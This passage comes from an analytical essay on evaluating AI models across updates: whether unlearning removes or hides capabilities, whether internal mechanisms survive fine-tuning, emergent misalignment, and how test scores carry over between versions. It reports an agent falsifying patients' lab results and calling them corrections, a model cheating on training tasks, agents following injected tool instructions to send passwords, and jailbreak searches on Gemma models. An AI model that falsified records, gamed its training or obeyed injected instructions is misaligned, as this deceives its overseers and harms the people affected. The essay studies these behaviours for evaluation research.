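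When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, while the circuit-broken ones still failed. The filtered models lacked facts but could use them when they were supplied, so a system that joined such a model to a search tool might have the ability that the model lacked. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity. This matters for Harding and Sharadin's main example, hate speech, which takes little specialised knowledge to write. It is therefore hard to see how any training could remove the ability from a model that otherwise writes fluently.

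The study's models were small by current standards and had not been trained as chat assistants. The researchers also note that stronger attacks might have recovered more.

A model can also lack a capability to varying degrees. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed individual medical tokens wherever they occurred, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Models evidently learn some medicine from documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned basic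 French from occasional scraps of French in English documents.

### When ignorance is cheaper to cure than suppression

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that suppressed knowledge took more training to restore than absent knowledge took to teach, the reverse of the results so far. Glarou and Jaggi also filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model *worse* at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Among models with about a billion parameters, the one with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the one with unlearning after filtering needed 0.15 million. The one with suppression steps throughout pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering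 alone.

The suppressed model can hardly have known more medicine than the filtered one, since both had trained on the same filtered text and the suppressed model had also trained against medical documents. With the filtered model as the twin, the suppressed model's saving is about −19. So if a capability takes a lot of training to restore, this can mean that the knowledge is absent, or that something in the weights makes it unusually hard to learn. Restoring it with little training is better evidence that the knowledge was there, but only in comparison with the right twin. The filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed at least 85 million. The models, subjects and standards for success all differed, so a token count from one study can't be applied to another.

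Newer unlearning methods also make restoration harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduces a technique that targets minor components of a model's internal activity, and reports that models recovered less of the forgotten material on all three datasets tested. This helps a developer who wants the knowledge to stay hidden, but given Glarou and Jaggi's result, making restoration harder isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

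A good score on a forgetting test is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which seems to concern classification models, found that some unlearning methods cut accuracy on the forgotten data to 0%, yet that accuracy could be fully restored. Even models retrained without the forgotten data had high accuracy on it after restoration, because they had inherited the relevant internal features from pretraining. Measuring how much less training a model needs to relearn a capability therefore requires a comparison model that was never trained on the relevant data, even in pretraining.

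### Settling the case of April's M

The evaluator should begin with prompts, because they leave the snapshot unchanged. If April's M reliably writes exploits under even one set of conditions, it has the capability, provided that the prompt doesn't contain the answers. If a long search finds no such conditions, she can fine-tune both M and a twin that never learned about exploits on text unrelated to them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a similar comparison for unlearning. It reports that an unlearned model tends to recover the forgotten material after harmless fine-tuning, while a model retrained from scratch without that material ideally does not. If April's M recovers the capability and the twin doesn't gain it, the refusal training only stopped the capability from showing.

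M might recover the ability only after training on text about exploits. The evaluator would then compare how much of this training M and the twin each need. If M needs far less, most of the ability was probably still there. If M needs about as much, the ability was probably gone, although leftover knowledge could be offsetting a new resistance to learning. If M needs far more, she can't tell from the amount of training alone whether any knowledge remains, and she would have to look for it in M's internal computation.

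The main practical obstacle is producing the twin, which for a large commercial model would require a second pretraining run. A filter that removed everything useful for writing exploits would probably also remove much of what M needs for writing secure code. A pair of smaller models would be cheaper, but the results may not scale. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing the suppression took 3 times as much effort as undoing filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at about a billion.

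## Whether the same mechanism survives an update

Suppose April's M, after retraining, again solves exactly 400 of the 500 coding problems. M could still be solving them in a different way, in which case it might do better or worse than before on problems outside the test. The mechanism of a behaviour is the internal computation that produces it. Two snapshots can have the same mechanism in any of three senses.

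Two snapshots of a model have the same input-output function if they give the same output for every input. Equal scores don't establish this, because two snapshots that each solve 400 of 500 problems may have only 300 of them in common. Snapshots use the same algorithm if they reach their outputs through the same steps. One person might work out 17 × 6 by adding 60 and 42, and another by adding six 17s, so they get the same answer with different algorithms. Snapshots share components if the same parts of the network carry out the computation. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, moves the components without changing the algorithm or the function. Training can also change what a component does, so shared components don't guarantee a shared algorithm.

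### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. The networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. Many networks learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, but they didn't all use the points in the same way.

Some networks used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which places the two numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, which is 1. This requires the network to multiply, which its attention step can do. Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one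 line through the centre, so the slice gives the answer. This method needs absolute values rather than multiplication.

Both algorithms give every candidate answer c a score and choose the highest. For the sum a + b on a single circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle from one number to the next, or 30° on a clock. For 3 + 4, the correct answer gets a score of 1 from Clock and 0.97 from Pizza. For 1 + 6, it gets 1 from Clock but only 0.26 from Pizza, because 1 and 6 are nearly opposite each other. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, and Pizza gives every answer a score of 0. The Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently on each. One such network got every sum right, but its accuracy fell to 32.8% when the researchers left it with one circle and to 91.4%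 when they left it with three.

An evaluator can also use the extra factor in the Pizza formula to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues define a measure, distance irrelevance, that is low when the correct answer's score depends heavily on the difference between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. Modest changes to a network's width or attention strength determined which algorithm it learned. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and others didn't use circles at all.

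Zhong and colleagues compared separately trained networks, not versions of one network, but their result also applies to updates. If a developer replaced a Clock network with a Pizza network under the same name, an accuracy test would not reveal the change. Pizza is sensitive to noise when the two numbers are nearly opposite, so if the developer later rounded the weights, the new network might make errors that Clock would have avoided.

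The fixed-weights view and the line view can both accept this case, since both allow different weights to provide the same ability. The case is awkward for anyone who agrees with Armstrong that a disposition is identical with its causal basis, because the update would then have replaced one ability with another, even though the network answers every question as it did before. Armstrong's defenders could reply that the two networks differ in their scores and in their response to noise, but "this network can add" is not a claim about either, so on their reading it would be about a property that nobody making the claim had in mind.

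### Fine-tuning that strengthens a mechanism

Many updates start from existing weights, and early studies suggested that these updates leave much of the old computation in place. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how models keep track of objects. The model reads seven statements such as "the apple is in Box F" and then must complete "Box F contains the". The paper compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Two of these had been fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet they scored 82% on the box problems, while Llama-7B scored 66%.

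To find the mechanism, Prakash and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier in the text. They replaced the signal between two parts of Llama-7B with the signal from a scrambled problem and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found a circuit of 72 heads that work together. They then replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, so that only these 72 could respond to the particular problem, and repeated the test in all four models.

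| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, using an adapter | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random groups of 72 attention heads scored 1% or less. The identified heads also served the same functions after fine-tuning. Some detect the position of the statement about the right box, some pass that position on, and some use it to retrieve the object. Copying the outputs of the retrieving heads from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the tuned model's level.

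Fine-tuning on arithmetic therefore changed the function, by making more answers correct, but not the algorithm. Whether the components stayed the same is less clear. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72, but most of the heads were not in the original circuit. They studied only one task, and they say that more tasks and models are needed to find out whether this pattern is typical.

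If M's coding circuit survived the April update, the evaluator would have a reason beyond similar scores to expect January's results to carry over. But this wouldn't settle what "M can write working code" refers to. Someone who takes M to be a fixed set of weights would say that two models contain the same circuit, while someone who takes M to be a line of successive versions would say that the shared circuit helps make them versions of the same system.

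### Fine-tuning that covers a mechanism

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some by converting a short program directly into weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In their main experiment, a model learned to count particular letters in a string, in some runs almost always a's, and was then fine-tuned to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. Given a string with five a's and nine b's, a model that did this would answer 6 instead of 9.

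After fine-tuning, models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining did well only on strings where adding one to the number of a's gave the right answer. They also became bad at their old task of counting a's. But when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the small computation that fine-tuning adds a wrapper. If f is the old computation and g is the wrapper, the tuned model computes g(f(x)), which here is f(x) + 1.

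The tuned model failed on ordinary strings in this case because the old mechanism survived. An evaluator who knew about that mechanism could have predicted failures that never showed up in the fine-tuning data. A preserved mechanism can therefore be a reason to expect bad results to carry over, as well as good ones.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both to write twists.

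| Training steps | Model that had stopped using twists | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model's head start suggests it had kept some of what it needed to write twists. How much of a mechanism survives also depends on the update. In the counting experiments, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate sometimes changed the old computation itself, so fine-tuning does not always just add a wrapper around it.

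### Comparing features before and after

Tracing a circuit reveals how a model does one task, but an update can change thousands of behaviours. Researchers have therefore developed "model diffing", which compares the internal activity of two snapshots more broadly. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for both snapshots. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a user's request for something harmful. For a base model and a chat model trained from it, the crosscoder approximates their activity h on a text x as

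h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,chat,

leaving out a constant in each case. Here f_j(x) is how active feature j is on the text, and the two d's are the feature's directions in the two models. If the direction in the base model has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Earlier researchers suggested that such features were concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

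Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were artefacts. The standard training method penalises a crosscoder for the length of each direction, so a concept that is weakly present in the base model may have its direction there shrunk to zero. The crosscoder may also represent the concept in the base model by combining other features, which makes it look absent. Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well each "chat-only" direction explained the base model's activity. In two versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. Limiting the number of active features instead of penalising length largely avoided both problems.

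They also checked whether the remaining features affected behaviour, by adding them to the base model's activity and running the result through the chat model's later layers. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the other half closed 6%. But over whole responses, the activity that the crosscoder did not capture mattered at least as much as the activity it captured. Finding no changed features is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

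A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses on different occasions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, still lists tracing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a challenge for model diffing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another artefact in a toy model whose true features were known. An apparent difference between shared and model-specific features arose when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 features, but disappeared when it had 4,096 entries for 450. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of running the tool on a case where fine-tuning has made no difference, to check for false positives.

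If April's M came from a new pretraining run with a different design, its attention heads would have no counterparts in January's M, but the two models' features may still be comparable. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and part for the features they share.

An evaluator who only wants to know how M's behaviour has changed may not need to look inside M. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that asking a language model to describe the differences between two models worked about as well as a feature-based method. But comparing answers alone could not reveal a change from Clock to Pizza, because both algorithms give the same answers.

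### A narrow update with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models on insecure code could make them give toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes this and later examples. In the paper's own experiments, fine-tuning on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires shifted models' behaviour on quite different measures, such as moral dilemmas.

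These results can be consistent with the evidence that fine-tuning changes little inside a model, because Prakash's and Jain's teams studied abilities, while emergent misalignment is mainly a change in propensities. A model that could already write insults may simply write them more often. The mechanisms behind its polite and toxic answers could both survive while the update changes which one operates.

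The effect is also less general than the first reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models tended to show it more strongly. Most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Two updates with the same data and purpose can therefore have very different side effects, depending on how long training lasts.

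*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature whose activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks, even though this model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The update had changed the model internally without changing its score, so an evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed a warning sign.

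The wider pattern of changes is harder to interpret. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that between 7% and 27% of features shifted at all during fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. We would expect this if fine-tuning had brought a different persona forward, so it gives some support to treating claims about honesty as claims about a persona. However, most of the features that shifted furthest concerned things like conversation structure.

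*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three misaligned models fine-tuned separately from the same base. Three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in all three models. Replacing the selected heads in the misaligned models with the base model's versions showed that these heads contributed to the bad behaviour. The same replacement made almost no difference to a harmless medical fine-tune. The location of the heads alone cannot show that the three models perform the same computation, and the paper does not conclude that they do.

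To undo the change, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* took a model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it on either correct code or good health advice. The model retrained on correct code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one retrained on health advice. The health advice may therefore have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without reversing as much of the original change. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead blocked selected features during fine-tuning, which suppressed the misalignment until longer training brought it back.

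Reversal experiments can mislead too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in response length in the training data. After they removed it, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. The toxic persona feature may therefore be a good indicator of emergent misalignment in the models where researchers found it, without being its general mechanism.

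Emergent misalignment is mainly a problem for the line view, since the fixed-weights view already requires a new test after any retraining. On the line view, "M is honest" is meant to cover future versions because they share M's training and most of its internal features, but a narrow update with no obvious connection to honesty can still make a later version dishonest. The system view avoids this problem because its claim is about how the current product behaves, but it gives no reason to expect the next version to behave the same way.

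### Testing whether a mechanism survived

An update can preserve the information inside a model but change how the model uses it. *Represented but misread* (2026) investigates this for judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. One of its methods joins the lower layers of a model before post-training to the upper layers of the same model after post-training, and vice versa. Zhou (2026) turns a similar exchange into a measurement in *Same Targets, Different Computation*.

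Zhou splits the old and updated models at the same layer and tests all four combinations of early and late layers. For each combination, Y is how strongly the model favours the updated model's choice of next token over the old model's. The measure is

C = [Y(new early, new late) − Y(new early, old late)] − [Y(old early, new late) − Y(old early, old late)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new late layers when they follow the new early layers, and the second is their effect when they follow the old ones. If C is near zero, the change to the late layers has about the same effect with either set of early layers. If C is positive, that effect depends partly on the changes to the early layers.

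On mathematics problems, the late layers of a model fine-tuned for mathematics had an effect of 3.43 when they followed the old early layers and 3.28 when they followed the new ones, a difference (C) of about −0.15. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average effect was 0.76 with the old early layers and 2.44 with the new ones, so C was 1.68. A large change in the late layers can therefore depend heavily on the early layers or hardly at all.

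Zhou fine-tuned copies of a base model to give identical responses in four formats, requesting the format in ordinary words for some copies and with a meaningless code for others. Both groups used the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but C was higher with the codes, by 5.56 for one base model and 4.18 for another, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs. Two updates from the same starting point can therefore produce the same responses while distributing the computation differently across layers. However, C does not identify the algorithm, and Zhou measures it at single tokens rather than over whole answers.

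To decide whether April's update preserved the way M writes code, an evaluator would need to choose a particular task, find the circuit for it in January's M, and work out what each part does, as Prakash and colleagues did. She would then replace each part in April's M with January's version and count the solutions lost. Suppose M loses 300 of its 400 solutions when a part is disabled, but only 5 when the part is replaced with January's version. If swapping the part between two snapshots that differ by a trivial amount of training loses 3, the January and April versions do nearly the same job. If the replacement loses 250 solutions instead of 5, they don't, or at least they no longer work with the same surrounding parts.

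She would also have to search April's M for its circuit from scratch, because the old circuit might still work while a new one accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. She would then have to change the problems in ways that should alter a particular part's output, and check that the part still responds as it did in January. If all the results match January's, the update has preserved the algorithm and the components for that task, even if the score has gone up. How closely they must match depends on what she wants to predict.

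All of this requires access to the weights, and replacing parts makes sense only if the two snapshots have corresponding parts. After a new pretraining run, or when only the outputs are available, the evaluator can look for patterns like the one that separates Pizza from Clock. If January's M failed more often as programs became longer, and April's M fails more often as programs use more variables, the algorithm has probably changed, even if both versions solve 400 problems. Matching patterns are weaker evidence that the algorithm is the same, because different algorithms can have the same weaknesses.

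## How far a test result on one version carries over to the next

An evaluator who can't examine M's weights has to judge the April version mostly from test results. Suppose she has January's score of 400 out of 500 but hasn't yet tested the April snapshot. Carry-over means using the January score as evidence about the April snapshot.

The evaluator can't tell from January's results alone whether they apply to later versions of M. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this kind of problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and first examined after that date. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, but the two words imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Similarly, "M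 solves about 80% of these problems" and "the January snapshot solves about 80% of these problems" fit January's results equally well, and one can be true and the other false only after the developer updates M. Testing the January snapshot on another 5,000 problems wouldn't help the evaluator choose between them.

### Five fields and what an update changes

Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit" for such inferences. A projection extends a result from cases that somebody has observed to cases that nobody has, and the audit records what each projection assumes and what supports it. It describes the result and the claim by the same five fields. For M, the record might look like this:

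| Field | January's result | The claim about April's M |
|---|---|---|
| Object | January snapshot | April snapshot |
| Population | Coding problems chosen by a written rule | Problems chosen by the same rule |
| Conditions | Bare prompt, one attempt, no means of running code | The same |
| Outcome | The code passes a set of checks | The same |
| Period | January | April until the next update |

Here the object and the period differ. If the developer also gives M a tool for running code, the conditions change, and if customers respond by sending longer programs, the population changes too. The argument that the result carries over needs separate evidence for each difference. A shared product name isn't evidence of this, and shared training isn't enough, because according to Reynolds it can make two versions' results depend on the same things without making the versions behave alike.

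Reynolds illustrates the audit with an imaginary law firm whose software drafts memos for lawyers to review. Of 200 memos on one kind of question, 38 had a serious defect before review and 1 had one after. The firm can be 95% confident that the true rate after review is below 2.35%, which meets the 3% limit it set in advance, so the claim about the tested version is "supported". The same claim about a later version is "unresolved", because the firm hasn't tested one. It would become "defeated" only if tests of the later version went badly enough. A customer who learns that January's result doesn't cover April's M therefore has no reason yet to think that M has got worse.

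Other parts of January's work outlast an update, as the task ratings do. Reynolds's firm could keep its rule for choosing memos, its reference answers, its scoring procedure, and its evidence about parts of the workflow that the update leaves alone. M's evaluator can keep the 500 problems, the checks, and the record of which problems the January snapshot solved, and collect only new answers. If the provider doesn't disclose enough for the evaluator to work out which fields have changed, Reynolds would have her make a narrower or conditional claim.

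Evidence about an unchanged part can still mislead. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts from the firm's old version are defective, 18 because they cite a case that doesn't exist and 2 because they leave out a case that matters. The lawyers catch every invented case and none of the omissions, so they catch 90% of the defects and 2 bad memos get through. The new version produces only 10 defective drafts, 2 with invented cases and 8 with omissions. Multiplying 10 by the old miss rate of 10% predicts 1 bad memo, but 8 get through. The lawyers work exactly as they did before, and both of the old figures were correct. What the calculation needs is

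final defect rate = draft defect rate × share of defects that review misses *for this version*,

and the last factor has changed along with the kind of mistake in the drafts. Reynolds describes a similar case and treats it as separate from a mismatch between fields, because the evaluator could fill in all five fields correctly and still not notice it.

If the evaluator tests April's M, the new result replaces the old one, so nothing has to carry over. When she can't retest everything, it helps to know how well old scores have predicted new ones. She needs to compare scores across several updates to find out, because testing one version on more problems gives her evidence only about that version. If M's developer has released 12 updates and none changed the score by more than 3 points, she has some reason to expect a similarly small change from the 13th, provided the developer made it in much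 the same way.

### A better score with 35 new failures

Suppose she does retest, and April's M solves 410 of the 500 problems, or 82%, including 45 that January's M failed. It also fails 35 that January's M solved.

| | April's M solves | April's M fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's M solved | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| January's M failed | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The net gain is 10 problems, or 2 percentage points. But in this test, M failed 35 (8.75%) of the 400 problems it used to solve.

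Since both snapshots attempted the same problems, she can use a paired test, which looks only at the 80 problems whose outcome changed. If neither snapshot were better overall, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 35 would occur about 31% of the time. The score rose 2 points, plus or minus about 3.5, so she can't rule out that April's M is slightly worse.

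Reynolds separates the net change from the total amount of change with two averages. If δ_i is the change in the score on problem i, and N is the number of problems, then

net change = (1/N) Σ δ_i

instability = (1/N) Σ |δ_i|.

For M, the net change is (45 − 35)/500 = 0.02, and the instability is (45 + 35)/500 = 0.16. A gap like this isn't unusual. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions and compared models' scores with and without it. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was less than 0.7 points in either direction, while the median instability was nearly 7 points. The researchers changed the questions rather than the models, but gains and losses cancel in the same way after an update. Neither average reflects the 55 problems that both snapshots fail, because those results didn't change.

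Some of the 80 changes might have occurred without any update. Sampling is partly random, so M can easily pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next if it solves that problem half the time. The evaluator can estimate how often this happens by running the January snapshot a second time. If the two January runs differ on 70 problems, the update may have had very little effect, but if they differ on only 10, the update probably caused most of the 80 changes.

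The average is good enough for a customer who sends M a steady variety of problems and can spot the failures. She will get about as many solutions as before, and perhaps a few more. It misleads a company that has built a nightly job around one of the 35 lost problems, since M's gains elsewhere won't make the job run. It can also mislead anyone whose problems are all of one kind. Suppose 60 of the 500 problems involve databases, and January's M solved 50 of them. If 30 of the 35 losses and none of the gains are database problems, M's score on those problems has dropped from 83% to 33% while its overall score has risen. A security team would instead want to check the 45 gains for dangerous tasks that M couldn't do before.

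*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on judging deployed systems, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects changes in use. If M scored much lower on new problems of the same difficulty than on the original 500, that would also suggest that its new training data had included those 500.

Abbas and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes:

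D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is what the system does with request x, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. This would reveal an update after which M often asked a question instead of writing code. It would miss all 80 changes in the table if M wrote code every time, because a wrong program and a right one are both answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score correctness as well.

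### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou started a well-known argument about version comparisons with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. GPT-4 was told to reason step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that worked when submitted exactly as GPT-4 wrote them fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

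Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on 500 primes and 0% on 500 composites without being able to tell them apart. The apparent loss of capability could therefore be a switch from one default answer to another.

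The drop on programming problems came largely from the change in code layout that Harding and Sharadin mention. The June version put formatting marks around its programs so that they would display neatly on a web page, and the scoring counted these marks as part of the program. With the marks removed, more of the June programs passed than the March programs.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers to the test, and on the mixed set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the March version must have been doing more than that under their prompt, while the June version may not have been. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less inclined to follow the instruction to reason step by step. That is a change in propensity, so another prompt might have restored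 the performance.

The original tests supported some claims about GPT-4 but not others. Testing only primes can't show whether a model can tell primes from composites, and whether code works exactly as submitted is a different question from whether the program is correct. Still, the first coding result was accurate for a company whose software fed GPT-4's answers straight into a program. Its product could break in June regardless of what GPT-4 was capable of, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes cause real trouble for users.

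### Safety scores across versions

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether models break rules to meet a target. In one of their 40 scenarios, a model has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others and described the changes as corrections. Each scenario has two wordings, one that demands the target and one that only makes meeting it attractive, so each model has up to 80 valid runs. A panel of language models judged the runs. Li and colleagues tested older and newer versions from nine product families on the same scenarios.

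| Family | Versions | Violations, older | Violations, newer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Minimax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
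| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The violation rate fell in five model families and rose in four. With only 40 scenarios, most of these changes could be due to chance, and only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly too large for that. At GPT-5.1's rate, GPT-5.5 would have had about 5 violations in 80 runs, but it had 17. The results are good evidence that a newer version can be less safe than the one it replaces, but they don't establish whether rises or falls are more common.

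Mitra (2026), *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found a similarly uneven pattern in Google's Gemma models. An automated search looked for prompts that would get each model to produce harmful content, and another language model judged the responses. The resulting prompts worked 21.3% of the time on the first generation, 19.0% on the second, 33.7% on the third and 12.3% on the fourth. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, and every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, complete separation between two models would occur by chance 10% of the time (in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three), so Mitra treats the pattern as suggestive. The models also ranged in size from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so they differed in more than their training.

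Mitra then tried the prompts found for each generation on the other three, and between 1.4% and 7.9% of them worked. Against Gemma 3, prompts from other generations worked at most 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for prompts from a new search. An evaluator who checked Gemma 3 only with prompts collected from Gemma 2 would have thought it far safer than it was. A fixed set of old attacks can reveal whether an old weakness has come back, but a new version can have new weaknesses that those attacks don't test for.

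*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents improved considerably. The test has 212 tasks in which an agent could do harm, such as by following an instruction in a tool's documentation to send passwords to an outside service. Each task has a harmless twin that requires similar work, such as sending public sample data at the user's request. An agent attempts each task and twin four times. A task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes its twin all four times, and even one harmful attempt at the task counts against the agent.

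| Versions | Harness | Harm, older to newer | Twins completed, older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | Claude Code | 52.8% to 20.9% | 92.0% to 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex | 70.4% to 63.6% | 97.2% to 97.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max to 3.8-Max | Claude Code | 70.9% to 33.3% | 92.5% to 94.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max to 3.8-Max | Mini-SWE-agent | 78.4% to 19.8% | 96.2% to 95.8% |

The twins are included because an agent can avoid doing harm by being unable to do the work. Suppose an old version can handle 40 of 100 tasks and does harm in 10 of those, while a new version can handle all 100 and does harm in 25. Harm has risen from 10% to 25% of all tasks, but both versions did harm in 25% of the tasks they could handle. Without the twins, an evaluator might conclude that the update had made the agent more reckless.

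The harness, meaning the software around the model, affected how much an update appeared to help. Moving from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max reduced the rate of harm by about 59 percentage points in Mini-SWE-agent and about 38 in Claude Code. Even without an update, GLM-5.3 did harm in 28.4% of tasks in one harness and 77.0% in another. An improvement measured in one harness may therefore not carry over to a customer who uses a different one.

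### Chance, graders and corrections

A large difference between two versions' scores can still be weak evidence that one is more capable if it comes from only a few runs. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (snapshots saved at different stages) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same cyber exercise. One succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, the Institute would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

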